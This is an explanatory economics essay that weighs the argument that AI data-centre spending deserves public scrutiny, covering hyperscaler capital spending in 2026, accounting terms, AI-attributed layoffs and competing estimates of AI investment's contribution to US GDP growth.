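# Is AI spending too large to ignore? Investment, job cuts and the economic case for scrutiny

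## The argument from the size of AI spending, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence systems run in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. The biggest spenders on these centres are the American technology companies Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google. The industry calls them hyperscalers, a term for companies that run very large data centres. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that together they expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago. Employers have also begun to cite AI when they lay people off. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers cited AI for about a fifth of those cuts,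 according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN that uses the same count.

Many people put these two facts together and conclude that AI deserves a hard look even from those who think the technology is overrated. Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The sums are large enough to matter to the whole economy.
2. Their size is evidence that the technology is important.
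3. AI is already costing people their jobs.
4. The spending can pay for itself only by replacing workers.
5. If the spending does not pay, people who never invested in it will lose too.
6. So AI deserves scrutiny, whether or not one believes in the technology.

Hardly any author relies on all of these premises, and some reach the conclusion while rejecting premises that others treat as essential.

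### Who relies on which premises

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, uses most of the list. In a Senate speech of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), he asked his colleagues to judge the AI companies by their conduct as well as their words: "Take a look at what they are doing." He said four companies were spending some $670 billion that year on data centres, ten times the cost of the Moon landing as a share of the economy. The comparison shows that the sums are huge and invites the inference that something huge must lie behind them. Sanders then turned to jobs, citing a Stanford finding that employment of younger workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to others, and to motive. In an opinion piece for Fox News, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he asks why any business would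 hire a person if it could install AI and cut its labour costs by 80 to 90 percent.

That question explains why a customer might buy AI. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the investment cannot pay off any other way. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person to make this claim, in an interview that Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*.

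In *Thinking of AI as a Social Problem*, the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan starts from the scale of the boom and sets aside nearly every question that people usually argue about: whether anyone will build artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most intellectual work), whether the data centres will be profitable, and which company will win. He writes, "I don't know, you don't know, and we don't need to know." He does claim that investors will lose patience, and that companies under pressure to show profits will sell the product they already have, whose main selling point is that it automates labour. On this view, AI only has to be cheap enough that employers will put up with worse work than their staff would do. The argument is weakest in assuming that the companies will succeed, because hospitals and film studios may find that they still need their staff,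 however hard AI companies push automation.

Some sceptics of AI reach a similar conclusion. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration, thinks the technology is mostly hype. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he rejects the idea that heavy investment shows a technology is important, and he doubts that AI is displacing many workers. He regards many announced AI layoffs as "AI washing", in which an employer names AI as the reason for a cut it would have made anyway. He also criticises a Sanders report that warned AI could replace 97 million jobs in ten years, because its key source was ChatGPT, which the senator's staff had asked to go through federal job descriptions. Scherer still wants policymakers to act, because he accepts that the sums are enormous and that a crash would hurt nearly everyone.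 The eight most valuable American companies, all deeply invested in AI, make up almost 40 percent of the S&P 500 share index, and debt pays for a growing share of AI construction.

Scherer's financial case has held up better than his technical one. His evidence that AI does not raise productivity includes a 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19 percent. By February 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson was reporting in *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs* (Thompson, 2026) that many top coders believed newer tools could permanently take over enormous chunks of their work. But Scherer's warning about a crash could hold even if AI is useful. He points out that many of the loans behind data centres fall due within a few years, so lenders could still fail if AI transforms the economy later than they expect.

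The writer Cory Doctorow, another sceptic, changes premise 4 by treating the replacement of workers as a promise that AI companies make to investors. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he describes the promise as being that your boss will fire you, keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. In his account, this promise attracts large investors whether or not the software can do your job, and ordinary people follow with their retirement savings.

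### What the conclusion can do without

So the case for scrutiny holds without premise 2, and Scherer's version also holds without premises 3 and 4. Either would be hard to defend without premise 1. If the sums were small, a failure would hurt the companies' shareholders and few others, so premise 5 would fail too. Concern about outsiders' losses is common in the financial press. In Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026), an analyst at the data firm PitchBook warns that one hyperscaler's failure could set off a market correction with "ripple effects to everyone else".

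Premises 4 and 5 are often combined into a dilemma in which workers lose if the spending pays off and savers lose if it fails. A passage from The Atlantic, reproduced in the LessWrong post *The AI bubble covered in the Atlantic*, takes this form. Both groups could also lose, since AI could do a great deal of paid work and still earn money too late to repay its lenders. The argument would be seriously damaged if both premises failed. If AI made money by letting people produce and sell more, or if it failed and the losses fell on shareholders who could afford them, little would remain of the argument from size. A critic would then have to rely on other grounds, such as electricity bills or the effect of chatbots on children, both of which Sanders raises.

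Premises 2 and 5 are in some tension. Anyone who takes the spending as evidence that AI is important is trusting investors' judgment, and should therefore worry less about a crash, since expecting one means thinking that investors are wrong, at least about the timing. Part of the argument's appeal is that a speaker can offer one premise to believers and the other to doubters, but a single listener cannot rely heavily on both.

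Testing premise 3 requires a distinction between two kinds of job loss. An *AI-attributed layoff* is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason. An *AI-caused job loss* is a job that would exist if AI did not, whatever the employer says. The Challenger count covers only the first kind, and general employment figures do not isolate the second. In November 2026, for example, employers shed 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that some observers think technology companies have been cutting staff to help pay for data centres. Under the second definition, AI caused those job losses, although no software took over the work. If that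 is common, premise 3 could be true even if the sceptics are right about the technology.

### The accounting, with one invented company

Most of the disagreement about whether AI spending can be profitable depends on a few accounting terms. If a company buys servers for $6 billion in cash, the $6 billion is *capital spending*, or capex. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips, rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity.

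The company spreads the $6 billion cost over the hall's *useful life*, which is the number of years it expects to use the hall. If the useful life is six years, the company subtracts $1 billion from its profit each year, a charge called *depreciation*. *Free cash flow* is the cash that the company's operations bring in, minus capital spending, so the full $6 billion is subtracted when the company pays it. This example assumes that operations bring in $5 billion a year and leaves out taxes and interest.

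| | Year of purchase | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Capital spending | $6 billion | none |
| Free cash flow | −$1 billion | $5 billion |
| Depreciation | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit | $4 billion | $4 billion |

In the year of purchase, the company reports a healthy profit but has $1 billion less in the bank, unless it borrows or sells shares. Over the full six years, with no further purchases, profit and free cash flow both total $24 billion, so they differ only in timing.

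The useful life, though, is the company's own estimate. If the servers are obsolete after three years, depreciation should have been $2 billion a year and profit $3 billion, and the company must buy a new hall three years sooner than it planned. Real companies use different useful lives for different assets. Alphabet generally depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years and data centres over seven to 40, according to a statement quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending. About 65 percent of Alphabet's infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on the equipment with the six-year life.

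Alphabet's accounts for that quarter look much like the first column of the table. The company earned $26.2 billion but had a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its capital spending was a record $51.4 billion (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), or 121 percent of the cash from its operations. Inventory for chip systems that it sells to others and a European Commission fine also reduced free cash flow. Alphabet was still profitable, but it had to find cash elsewhere, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

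If the company tells investors that it will spend $6 billion next year, that forecast is *guidance*. If it signs a contract for a second server hall to be delivered in 2029, it has made a *purchase commitment*, which does not yet count as capital spending and so is not in the headline totals. The *required revenue* of the first hall is the yearly income it must bring in to cover depreciation, running costs and a normal return. With $1 billion of depreciation, $1 billion for power, staff and repairs, and a 10 percent return on the $6 billion, the required revenue is $2.6 billion a year. Premise 4 is a claim about where such income can come from.

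Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. Premise 1 can refer to the level of GDP or to its growth. Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* explains why the difference matters: building data centres is not an especially large part of the economy, but the change in that spending has been large compared with the change in all spending. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. A high score does not mean that the job will disappear, because a worker whose tasks go faster may become more valuable to an employer.

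### Attention, scrutiny, condemnation, restriction

Thompson complains that people arguing about AI conflate separate questions: whether it is useful, whether it can think, whether it is a bubble, and whether it is good or bad for us. A person can consistently believe that AI is both useful and a bubble, as Thompson did for much of 2025. People also conflate the separate conclusions they draw from AI spending.

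The mildest claim is that AI deserves *attention*, meaning that people should follow the subject and not dismiss it as a fad. Premise 1 is almost enough to support this. *Scrutiny* means closer examination by voters, reporters, regulators or legislators. They might ask who has lent the money for a data centre, how long its chips will really last, or whether an employer that blames AI for a layoff uses any AI. The case for scrutiny assumes that people outside the industry stand to lose something and could learn something useful by looking. Accepting it does not commit anyone to a particular law.

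To *condemn* the spending as a mistake, one needs a forecast that the returns will fall short. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, raises this possibility in *The greatest capital misallocation in history?* (Marcus). The size of the spending doesn't settle the question, because a large investment may be a good one. *Restriction* requires a reason to think that a limit would do more good than harm. Condemnation doesn't supply that reason, since one can believe that the hyperscalers are wasting their money and still see no need to stop them. One can also favor restriction while believing that they are investing shrewdly, on the grounds that the profit would come out of other people's wages.

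Sanders is close to that last position, and his February speech moves quickly through several of these conclusions. He says that Congress is far behind in understanding the technology, lists questions that its members and the public "should be asking", and ends by announcing a bill to ban new AI data centres, which he also calls a moratorium. By the time of a later Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (Sanders), he had introduced the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and the article says that the moratorium would last until strong national safeguards are in place. His reason for going from scrutiny to restriction is that the industry moves so fast that democracy needs a pause to catch up. But that adds a premise about the speed of legislatures to the five listed above. An opponent could accept all five and still reply that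 Congress can hold hearings, demand figures and write safeguards while the building goes on.

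## How much is being spent

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on long-lived assets between July and September 2026. That was 84 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to Fitzgerald, and not far short of the roughly $250 billion they spent in all of 2024. The table shows each company's spending for the quarter and how it has changed its guidance for calendar 2026, in billions of dollars.

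| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | just over 210 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

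The companies' own statements support this. In its results for the quarter, Amazon (2026) reports $168.3 billion of cash from operations over the 12 months to September and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. The difference, $210.7 billion, is its capital spending. That is $94.8 billion more than in the previous 12 months, an increase the company attributes mainly to AI. Alphabet's release lists $51.355 billion of capital spending for the quarter, which Rijo calculates is 40 percent of revenue, up from 23 percent a year earlier. Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft itself reported the $45.2 billion.

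Nearly all of the rise in spending guidance came between January and the end of July. Alphabet raised its range twice, first to $180–190 billion and then in July to $195–205 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Amazon added $20 billion in July to a plan that was already far above the $128 billion it spent in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In October the total barely moved, because Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount. Microsoft's cut is poor evidence that the boom is cooling. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeds supply. She has an interest in saying so, but revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent in a year.

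The companies' guidance only roughly predicts what they will spend. To reach even the bottom of their ranges, Meta has to spend about $49 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and Alphabet $63 billion, both far more than either has ever spent in a quarter. Amazon, by contrast, would have to slow its spending sharply to stay within its plan. Fitzgerald's running totals imply that it had spent about $175 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $45 billion for the rest of the year. Part of the mismatch may arise because Fitzgerald includes leases and Amazon's cash forecast does not.

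The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it might be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but the opportunity would not last that long. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects total spending on technology infrastructure to reach $1.2 trillion that year, up from $790 billion in 2026 and $404 billion in 2025, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

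### What the total includes

These companies' capital spending totals include more than AI. Amazon is the clearest case. Its $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio reports, and warehouses for its retail business. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65 percent. Even some of the AWS spending isn't for AI, since the division also runs ordinary websites and databases.

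Nobody outside the companies can separate their AI spending from their other spending exactly. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) conclude that the trend in these companies' spending clearly reflects an AI boom but that the level is hard to interpret. For national data on computer purchases, they describe extending the pre-2023 trend and treating any spending above it as AI spending. A cruder version for the four companies assumes that none of the $250 billion they spent in 2024 was related to AI, and that they would have kept spending that much every year. Their 2026 guidance exceeds that baseline by at least $470 billion. Some of the increase will go on satellites and warehouses, but the assumption about 2024 pushes the estimate of AI spending down considerably, because the AI boom was well under way by then.

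Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reports that this included higher costs for memory and storage. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, as an increasingly binding constraint. But the cost of a given amount of processing power has fallen steeply in recent years. A company that doubles its spending may therefore get much more or much less than twice the computing capacity. This matters little for premise 1, which is about money, but it makes the dollar totals an unreliable measure of technical progress.

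The total is also harder to calculate because companies differ in how they count *finance leases*, which are rental contracts that work much like buying in instalments. Meta's $34.91 billion includes the principal it repaid on such leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Names Dave Brown to Succeed Santosh Janardhan as Infrastructure Chief* (2026). Fitzgerald includes finance leases in Amazon's $78.7 billion, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion for the same quarter.

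The gap is wider at Microsoft, which paid $39.4 billion in cash, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), compared with the $45.2 billion total. Finance leases and equipment received but not yet paid for usually explain most of such a gap. The choice of measure affects the growth rate even more than the level. Microsoft's cash spending more than doubled in a year, while its total rose by only about 30 percent. Two companies' growth rates are therefore comparable only if both use the same measure.

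### What the total leaves out

When a company rents space in someone else's data centre, the rent is a running cost and doesn't appear in capital spending. Soto and colleagues warn that the headline figures could increasingly understate the build-out, because the hyperscalers are leasing more of their capacity. Alphabet, for example, told investors in July that its profit margin would come under modest pressure because it was making up for shortages by renting cloud capacity from other companies, at a higher cost than running its own.

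Meta has found another way to keep a data centre largely off its books. It owns 20 percent of two projects, in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected combined cost of $41 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will contribute its share, about $8 billion, and lease the buildings from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Other investors supply the remaining $33 billion. Meta will use the buildings as if it had paid for them in full, but most of the construction cost will not appear in its capital spending while they are being built.

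The four-company total also omits all other builders, including Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Soto and colleagues track two of the others, the software company Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Omitting AI labs like OpenAI matters less, because they rent much of their computing from the hyperscalers, whose capital spending already includes the machines. If Otto's $790 billion covers the big four plus the other builders that analysts follow, those others add less than a tenth to the four companies' guidance. But her figure is a forecast, and it may well miss private and Chinese companies.

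### Contracts for later years

Alphabet has also signed contracts for far more than it will spend this year. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and another $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet begun, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. It had also made $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and would have to pay if the tenants did not.

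The purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of Alphabet's capital spending at the 2026 rate, but they are not a forecast of that spending. They cover electricity, a running cost, and video rights, which have little to do with data centres. They also cover inventory for the chip systems Alphabet sells, which buyers will count as their own capital spending. Alphabet's total inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September.

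Adding the commitments to the yearly totals would count some purchases twice. A server that Alphabet orders one year and receives the next appears first in its commitments and then in its capital spending. The guarantees differ from both because Alphabet pays nothing on them unless a tenant defaults.

The commitments make the spending hard to stop. A company can quickly drop its guidance, but breaking a signed contract usually costs money. Alphabet's obligations run past 2031, so a good part of its spending in the next few years no longer depends on whether its managers stay enthusiastic about AI. That matters more than the exact sum to the argument that AI spending is too large to ignore.

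### How one data centre becomes three announcements

Some press reports give larger figures than these, often because they add up announcements that overlap. Suppose an AI lab agrees to rent $10 billion of computing from a cloud company over five years. The cloud company builds a $7 billion data centre to serve the lab, and $4 billion of that money goes to a chipmaker. If each company announces its own figure, the total is $21 billion, even though some of the same money has been counted more than once.

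| Announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| The lab's rental contract | $10 billion |
| The cloud company's new data centre | $7 billion |
| The chipmaker's order | $4 billion |
| Sum of the announcements | $21 billion |
| Investment in new assets | $7 billion |

Although none of the three companies has exaggerated, the sum is three times too large because it adds together the cost of the data centre, the cost of the chips inside it and the rental income that is supposed to pay for it.

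Real contracts are more complicated, because the same companies are often customers, suppliers and rivals at once. Amazon's release lists OpenAI, Oracle, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia among the customers with new AWS agreements. Meta is therefore renting computing from Amazon, another of the four hyperscalers, while it builds its own, and Nvidia is renting from a company that buys its chips. Alphabet's order book includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

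Signed contracts that have yet to turn into revenue stand at $578 billion for AWS, $568 billion for Alphabet and $677 billion for Microsoft's commercial business, about $1.8 trillion in all. Adding this to the companies' capital spending would involve double counting, because much of it is what customers have promised to pay for using the data centres that the capital spending builds. Totals based on capital spending mostly avoid double counting, because a server is normally an asset on only one company's books. That is the best reason to prefer them, even though they miss a lot of leased capacity.

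### Comparing the sums with the US economy

US GDP was a little over $30 trillion in 2025. Divide the four companies' guidance of $720–740 billion by that, and the result is about 2.4 percent. (GDP will be somewhat higher in 2026, which would lower the ratio slightly.)

The 2.4 percent figure compares the four companies' capital spending with the size of the US economy, but it is not AI's share of American output. The companies build all over the world, and a data centre in Ireland or India adds nothing to US construction. Even in the United States, much of the money buys imported equipment, which does not count towards US GDP. Samsung and SK Hynix, both Korean, account for roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. Capital spending also includes land, and buying land only changes who owns it. Working out how much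 the spending adds to American growth requires a separate calculation.

Subject to that caution, the four companies' plans amount to a much larger share of GDP than Apollo or the telecoms boom did at their peaks. NASA spent about $5.9 billion in 1966, the height of the Moon race, or roughly 0.7 percent of GDP, and about half of that went to Apollo. American telecoms companies' capital spending peaked in 2000 at roughly $120 billion, a little over 1 percent of GDP. Railways are harder to compare because nobody compiled GDP in the nineteenth century and historians have had to reconstruct it. Estimates for the peak years run from about 2 percent to about 6 percent, so whether the plans match the railways depends on the estimate used.

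The Apollo comparison is the most popular and probably the least fair. Sanders's ratio of ten to one is roughly what one gets by comparing a single year of AI spending with an average year of Apollo. The ratio is about six to one against Apollo's peak year, and about three to one against all of NASA's spending in 1966. The spending also differs in kind, since NASA spent taxpayers' money, mostly with American contractors, and did not expect to earn it back.

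The telecoms boom is a closer match, since private companies paid for it in the hope of profit. But the telecoms figure covers a whole industry in one country, while the AI figure covers four companies worldwide and includes some of Amazon's warehouses. Some of these differences overstate AI spending relative to telecoms and others understate it, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The main difficulty in comparing AI spending with railway building is that the assets last for different lengths of time. Track and tunnels served for decades, whereas Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. To keep the computing capacity they are buying now, the hyperscalers will have to replace most of the equipment in the early 2030s. Even at the same share of GDP, a year of AI spending therefore produces fewer lasting assets than a year of railway building did.

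Hong (2026), in *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year*, compares Meta's plan with national military budgets and finds that it exceeds all but those of the United States, China and Russia. The comparison uses the top of Meta's range, and it sets a company buying equipment against governments that spend much of their money on wages and pensions. It shows how unusual it is for one company to spend this much, but it does not indicate whether the spending matters to the economy.

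### How far size alone supports premise 1

Using the strictest figures available, which count only AWS at Amazon and only cash payments at Microsoft, reduces the third-quarter total from $210 billion to about $177 billion. That is still an annual rate of about $700 billion, without counting leased buildings or other builders. What counts as AI spending is open to debate, but the total is large even by this narrow count.

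Premise 1 also claims that the sums are large enough to matter to the whole economy, which depends partly on where the money goes. If only a third of it paid for goods and work produced in the United States, that third would equal about 0.8 percent of GDP, slightly more than NASA's share at the height of the Moon race. That is enough to affect builders, electricity suppliers and chipmakers, but it doesn't mean the rest of the economy depends on it. A steady 0.8 percent would add nothing to growth from one year to the next, though a sudden stop could be painful, especially if much of the money was borrowed.

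## How much of US economic growth comes from AI investment

Estimates of the share of US growth in 2025 that came from AI investment range from almost nothing to 92 percent, even though economists based them on much the same government data. Most of the gap comes from how they treated imported equipment, and the rest from which months they looked at and what they counted as AI.

### How a server enters GDP

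Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company in Ohio pays $100 for a server made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $100, and GDP does not change. If the company instead pays $100 to local builders who use American materials, GDP rises by the full $100.

| Purchase | Investment | Exports | Imports | GDP |
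|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server made in Taiwan | +100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Construction work in Ohio | +100 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Server made in Taiwan, with $40 of American design in its price | +100 | +40 | +100 | +40 |

Subtracting the server as an import cancels the amount it added to investment, because it was made abroad and isn't American output. Buying it therefore doesn't lower GDP. But the subtraction makes measured growth sensitive to the import data. In June 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, raised its estimate of first-quarter growth by half a percentage point, mainly because it had cut its estimate of imports (*GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, 2026).

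The last row of the table matters because American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips while Asian factories make them. The American part of the price should appear in the accounts as an export of services. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the accounts may miss some of it, which would understate what the boom adds to GDP.

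Timing can also distort estimates for a single quarter. If a server arrives in March and the company installs it in April, AI imports rise in the first quarter and AI investment rises in the second. Total GDP is still correct because the server counts as inventory in between, but an estimate that compares only AI investment with AI imports will show a loss in the first quarter and a gain in the second.

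### How much of the equipment comes from abroad

About 90 percent of the high-tech equipment that American companies buy comes from abroad, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026). The imported share of the whole AI build-out is lower because local workers put up the buildings. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) assumes that imports supply close to 90 percent of computers, 80 percent of communication equipment and 10 percent of construction, or 75 percent overall. He adds that, based on trade data, the true share could be higher.

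AI-related products rose from 15 percent of all US imports in 2023 (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*) to 23 percent in 2025 (Bove 2026, *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*), according to a study by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed. Imports of these products grew by 73 percent over the two years, while all other imports grew by 3 percent. If AI trade had grown only as fast as other trade, the goods deficit in 2025 would have been about $194 billion smaller. Only about half of Waugh's category is computer hardware. The rest includes wiring and cooling systems, some of which presumably went into ordinary buildings. *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses' import growth in 2025* (Monroe 2026) likewise finds that AI-related goods account for most of the recent growth in the inputs that businesses import.

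### The estimates for 2025

The 92 percent figure is Furman's, from September 2025. As Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, he took the first half of that year and two categories of investment: information-processing equipment and software. They made up 4 percent of GDP but 92 percent of its growth, and without them GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. The calculation leaves imports in. It also covers a good deal that has nothing to do with AI, since information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments, as Knightley (2026) points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

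The two percentages are compatible because growth measures only the change in GDP. For example, an economy might produce $1,000 one year, including $40 of technology investment, and $1,010 the next, including $49. Technology investment is still less than 5 percent of the economy, but it accounts for $9 of the $10 increase, or 90 percent of growth. If everything else had grown by $19 instead of $1, the same $9 would have been about a third of growth.

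So a high share of growth may mean only that the rest of the economy was weak, as it was in early 2025. Official figures at the time showed GDP shrinking at a 0.6 percent rate in the first quarter and growing at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. Furman's two categories made up 92 percent of that growth, or about 1.5 percentage points. The BEA has since revised the accounts back to 2021, as it announced in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). The revised growth rates for the two quarters are 0.1 and 4 percent, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). If the two categories still added 1.5 points, their share would drop from 92 to about 73 percent without any change in AI spending.

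*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses more categories and a longer period. It covers hardware, software, research and development, and data centres, and compares the boom with the dot-com years from the mid-1990s to 2000. Its best-known result is that AI-related investment made up 39 percent of growth. Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026) dates that figure to the third quarter of 2025, but the abstract of the St. Louis post refers to the first nine months, which fits the data much better. GDP grew at 4.3 percent in the third quarter, so 39 percent would be nearly 1.7 points, even though investment in equipment and software had slowed sharply. Over nine months, 39 percent comes to about 1 point, roughly what such investment adds before subtracting imports. On that basis,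 the dot-com comparison is fair. Equipment and software together added about as much to growth in the first half of 2025 as in the late 1990s, though imports offset part of it (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

Carpinelli and colleagues subtract technology imports, which lowers their estimate of the contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Their estimates for the next two quarters are 0.6 and 0.2. They put the average at around 20 percent of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15 percent.

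Software may account for almost all of what remains after imports. Private investment is a little under a fifth of GDP, so their figures for software's part in investment growth convert to roughly 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 percentage points of GDP growth in the three quarters. That is nearly the whole contribution after imports, so hardware and imports roughly offset each other. Estimates of how much AI added in 2025 therefore depend heavily on how much of the growth in software one credits to AI, which can't be determined from the national accounts.

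This makes it more plausible that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, as Jan Hatzius, chief economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, has said. He gave imports as a major reason, since much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and Korea instead. His view is consistent with the Bank of Italy's figures if most of the software would have been written anyway.

| Estimate | Period in 2025 | What it counts | Subtracts imports? | Share of growth |
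|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half | Information-processing equipment, software | No | 92% |
| St. Louis Fed | First nine months | Hardware, software, research, data centres | Apparently not | 39% |
| Bank of Italy economists | First nine months | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | About 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | Full year | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |

### The Federal Reserve's method and the figures for 2026

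The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues gives the most explicit method. It sums the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Each contribution is roughly the category's share of GDP multiplied by its growth. A category that makes up 2 percent of GDP and grows by 5 percent in a quarter adds about 0.4 percentage point to the annual rate (0.02 × 5 × 4 quarters). The full formula includes a small correction for compounding. The note then adds net exports of computers and their parts, which are negative because the US imports far more of them than it exports.

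By this method, AI investment added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, Axios reports, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. That implies a contribution of 1.18 points before imports. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment added 0.75 points before subtracting imports and only 0.14 after.

The method probably subtracts too little for imports. Some imported computers go to households, so the note scales computer imports down by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. But clothes and toys lower that share, and servers go almost entirely to businesses. If the share were two-thirds, for example, leaving out the adjustment would raise the first-quarter drag from imports to about 0.68 point and cut AI's net contribution to 0.5 point. The note also omits communication equipment, some of which goes into data centres, and this has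 the opposite effect.

Points of growth are also safer to quote than shares, because shares change when total growth is revised. When the note appeared, official growth was 0.5 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 2.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, so AI's share was 28 percent and 35 percent, respectively. The BEA now puts growth at 0.2 and 2.5 percent. If AI's contributions in points are unchanged, the shares become 70 and 29 percent, and the fourth quarter has the higher share even though AI added almost nothing to growth in that quarter.

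Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, used the same data to make three estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in the second quarter of 2026. He compared GDP with a year earlier, which smooths out quarterly swings.

| What counts as AI investment | Share of growth over the year |
|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% |
| Only computers and software | 44% |
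| The narrower measure, minus net technology imports | 36% |

Knightley considers 36 percent the fairest figure but lowers it to about a third because some of the investment is unrelated to AI. His price adjustment is the weak point. Chip prices have risen sharply, so he uses a price index for electronic components to work out how much of the extra import bill reflects more equipment. If that index rose faster than the prices of the servers that companies imported, he has subtracted too little for imports.

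In the third quarter, by contrast, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors took away, the economist Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). His comparison leaves out data centre construction, which would add a little. Yet GDP grew at a 4.3 percent rate, the fastest in the seven quarters that Brown charts. Brown attributes the upward revision from 3.4 percent to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, fuelled by AI and software. But the BEA also revised AI-related imports up, so the extra AI investment explains less of the upward revision than it first appears to.

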